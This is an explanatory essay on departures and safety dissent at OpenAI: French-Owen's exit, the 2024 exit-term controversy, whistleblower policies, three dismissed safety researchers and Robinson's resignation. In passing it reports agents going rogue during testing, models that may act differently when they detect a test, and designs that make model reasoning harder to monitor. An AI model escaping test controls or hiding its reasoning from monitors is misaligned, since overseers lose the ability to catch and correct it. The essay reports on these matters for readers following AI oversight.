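French-Owen explains his departure near the start of the essay. He writes that there "wasn't any personal drama" in the decision and that he was "deeply conflicted" about it. He had found it hard to go from founding a company to being one of 3,000 employees, and he was craving a fresh start. He thought it entirely possible that the work would draw him back, because he could hardly imagine building anything with as much impact as AGI.

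The explanation fits the rest of the essay. He had worried from the start about giving up his freedom, and by the summer of 2025 he had done what he joined to do. He also had reason to raise the subject himself. Meta was then hiring OpenAI researchers with pay packages reportedly in the nine figures, as Shibu noted, and French-Owen complains in a footnote that people read drama into any leader's exit.

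The summary above Shibu's article shortened French-Owen's phrase "no personal drama" to "no drama", which is a broader claim. His phrase rules out a falling-out with a manager or colleague, but not disagreement with the company, and he did disagree with it about publishing safety work. He was explaining his own motive for leaving. He doesn't discuss how OpenAI treats employees who object to its decisions, or describe a case in which anyone objected.

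### How much a calm goodbye can tell

A made-up example shows how far a reader can rely on such a statement. Suppose that 200 people leave a company, 100 of them contented and 100 discontented. Of the contented, 90% write that there was no drama. So do 50% of the discontented, who would rather go quietly. Readers then see 90 statements from contented people and 50 from discontented ones, and the chance that any one of the authors was contented is

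90 / (90 + 50) ≈ 64%.

Before reading the statement, the reader would have put it at 50%. The statement has helped a little.

The answer depends mostly on what share of discontented people write the reassuring sentence. If only 10% did, the answer would rise to 90%, and if 80% did, it would fall to 53%. A contract that forbids criticism raises that share. So does equity, because shareholders lose money if the company's reputation suffers. People who hope to return, or who will need references, investors or customers in the same industry, also have a reason to be gracious, and some people dislike quarrelling in public.

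French-Owen had at least one of these reasons, since he was openly considering a return. But the sentence in the example stands alone, while his came with several thousand words of detailed enthusiasm and some complaints. A reader of the whole essay can reasonably start by assuming he was more likely content than not.

Readers can learn more from the reassurance when it is missing than when it is given. In the example, 60 people leave without giving it, and only 10 of them are content.

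### The exit terms of 2024

OpenAI's exit agreements once gave departing employees a serious reason to stay silent. In May 2024, the month French-Owen joined, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that the clause existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

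Altman wrote on X that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

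Two of OpenAI's most senior researchers left that same month, and Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, said in *OpenAI* that the events seemed "highly related". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, had voted six months earlier to remove Altman as chief executive. In his farewell, he said he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control future AI systems, wrote within days that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sutskever may have been sincere, but someone who read only his farewell would have learned nothing about the earlier conflict.

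In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked the labs to drop non-disparagement clauses that cover criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way for employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and to allow open criticism that doesn't reveal trade secrets. They also wanted a promise not to punish employees who go public with confidential information about risks after every other route has failed.

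In July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required employees to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up government whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports, whatever an employee has signed. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected these disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

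French-Owen left about a year after OpenAI withdrew the clause, and his essay does not mention exit terms. What he signed in 2025 is not publicly known, so we can't assume that he was under the old terms or that he was free of any restriction. Like nearly every technology worker, he would have had a duty to protect trade secrets. If he kept equity, he also had a financial reason to be tactful, regardless of his exit terms.

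### Reporting a concern from inside

Employees who stay need a safe way to object. Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (January 2026 version), staff can take a concern to a manager, the legal or personnel teams, or a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The company promises not to retaliate against people who report in good faith, and it leaves them free to go to a government agency. Such reports are protected disclosures, meaning that the law or company policy forbids retaliation for them.

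An engineer who tells a regulator about a danger is much better protected than one who tells a journalist. The policy therefore does not meet the last request in the "Right to Warn" letter, for protection when an employee goes public after other options have failed.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, campaigned in 2025 for frontier labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI was then the only one that had published its full policy, having done so after the row over its exit terms. AIWI also wanted evidence that the policies work, such as how many reports a company receives and what happens to them. The same standard makes sense for the 2026 text, because a company can easily promise not to retaliate, and staff will judge that promise by what happened to the last person who relied on it.

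Other labs had published less on reporting channels, though Anthropic had gone further in one respect. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures its models need, provides a way to report anonymously when the company breaks its own rules. Anthropic also promises in the policy that no non-disparagement clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that the clause exists. The company had used such clauses in some severance agreements and stopped using them in July 2024. Google's public code of conduct forbids retaliation in general terms and has no specific provision for the risks of advanced AI.

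### Three dismissals

OpenAI's handling of its safety staff became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

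OpenAI responded the next day, calling the matter a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR, the outside evaluator.

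The researchers do make that link, at least for Korbak. He was the technical point of contact for METR while it investigated a security incident involving OpenAI's agents, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He also says a guard took his badge and walked him out.

Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), says the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain that she had been given access to the account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own. She accidentally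 clicked on a sensitive one and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. Researchers can often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and may catch bad intentions there, but a new design could make that reasoning harder to read. According to the letter, he discussed what he was doing with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

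All three also deny leaking to The Information for an article about a design that is harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to agree on limits with other companies. That is a plausible reason not to leak, but it doesn't prove they didn't.

The two sides may be describing some of the same conduct. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues say the investigation had no precedent and the company was still developing the relevant policies while the investigation was under way. Korbak could have written to METR in good faith and still have broken a rule. OpenAI could also have applied an ordinary confidentiality rule to work it had asked him to do with outsiders. A reader would need the messages and the rules in force when he sent them to decide between the two accounts, and neither side's public account includes these.

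The three cases also need separate judgements, because OpenAI could be right about one person and wrong about another. Opening an executive's email is different from telling an evaluator too much. An employer has legitimate reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, including the employees' privacy and a possible lawsuit. But OpenAI has given so few details that its remaining staff can't tell which conduct it objected to.

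That uncertainty is the letter's main complaint, and the letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The Raising Concerns Policy might not have helped Korbak, because by his account he was doing an assigned job with an evaluator the company had invited in, not reporting misconduct.

OpenAI staff could still express opinions in public. According to the letter, 394 of them signed that summer's "Pacing the Frontier" petition, whose key term Wang had coined. OpenAI says its objection concerned the handling of information, and helping an investigator involves handing over company information in a way that signing a petition does not. The letter's writers also feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. It did not, and in November it included METR in its pilot of embedded assessments.

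### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic at the start of October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which draws on a TechCrunch report, he led the writing of the safety reports released with major launches. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between his resignation and the three dismissals.

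Robinson writes that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error. It releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a process it calls iterative deployment. He argues that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable, and points to OpenAI's failure that summer to stop its agents from going rogue during testing. He attributes such mistakes to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", in a passage quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

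He wants frontier labs to run more like nuclear power stations or airlines, with several layers of safeguards and slow, careful planning, so that one person's error cannot lead to disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him saying that AI companies don't know how to do this "but other people do". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

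The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because engineers know fairly well how a reactor fails and can design a backup for each kind of failure, while nobody has a comparable list for a model that may behave differently when it detects a test. Learning what to guard against probably requires some trial and error. Robinson's case is strongest for ordinary failures, such as a badly secured test environment, because other industries know how to prevent them.

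### One company, different jobs

Robinson was at OpenAI for three and a half years, including all of French-Owen's time there, and they describe it similarly. Constantin quotes Robinson as saying that his former colleagues are smart, work hard and try to make good choices, which is close to French-Owen's defence of the people he met. Both also describe a rush to launch. French-Owen was proud of building Codex in seven weeks, but Robinson thinks a company that sprints from one launch to the next cannot take enough care.

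They may not disagree much in principle. In February 2025, while still at OpenAI, French-Owen published a post about when a company should stop chasing successes and start preventing failures. He argued that a young start-up can survive many mistakes because one good result makes up for them, but a mature company must reduce the number of things that can go wrong because its customers need everything to work. He was writing about software customers and thought that most AI models were still in the early phase. Robinson in effect argues that OpenAI has left that phase but still works as if it were in it.

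French-Owen left in June 2025, more than a year before the incident that METR investigated, so his essay is not evidence of how OpenAI would behave when outsiders were examining a serious failure.

His job kept him away from this kind of conflict as well. A product engineer and the company usually both want a successful launch, and the engineer can talk about the work once it is public. French-Owen wrote freely about Slack, the code and the cost of graphics processors. A safety researcher may have to tell a manager that a launch should wait, or give an outside evaluator information that the company would prefer to keep. Korbak's job required him to talk to METR about a failure during the investigation. Nothing French-Owen describes doing on Codex required a conversation like that.
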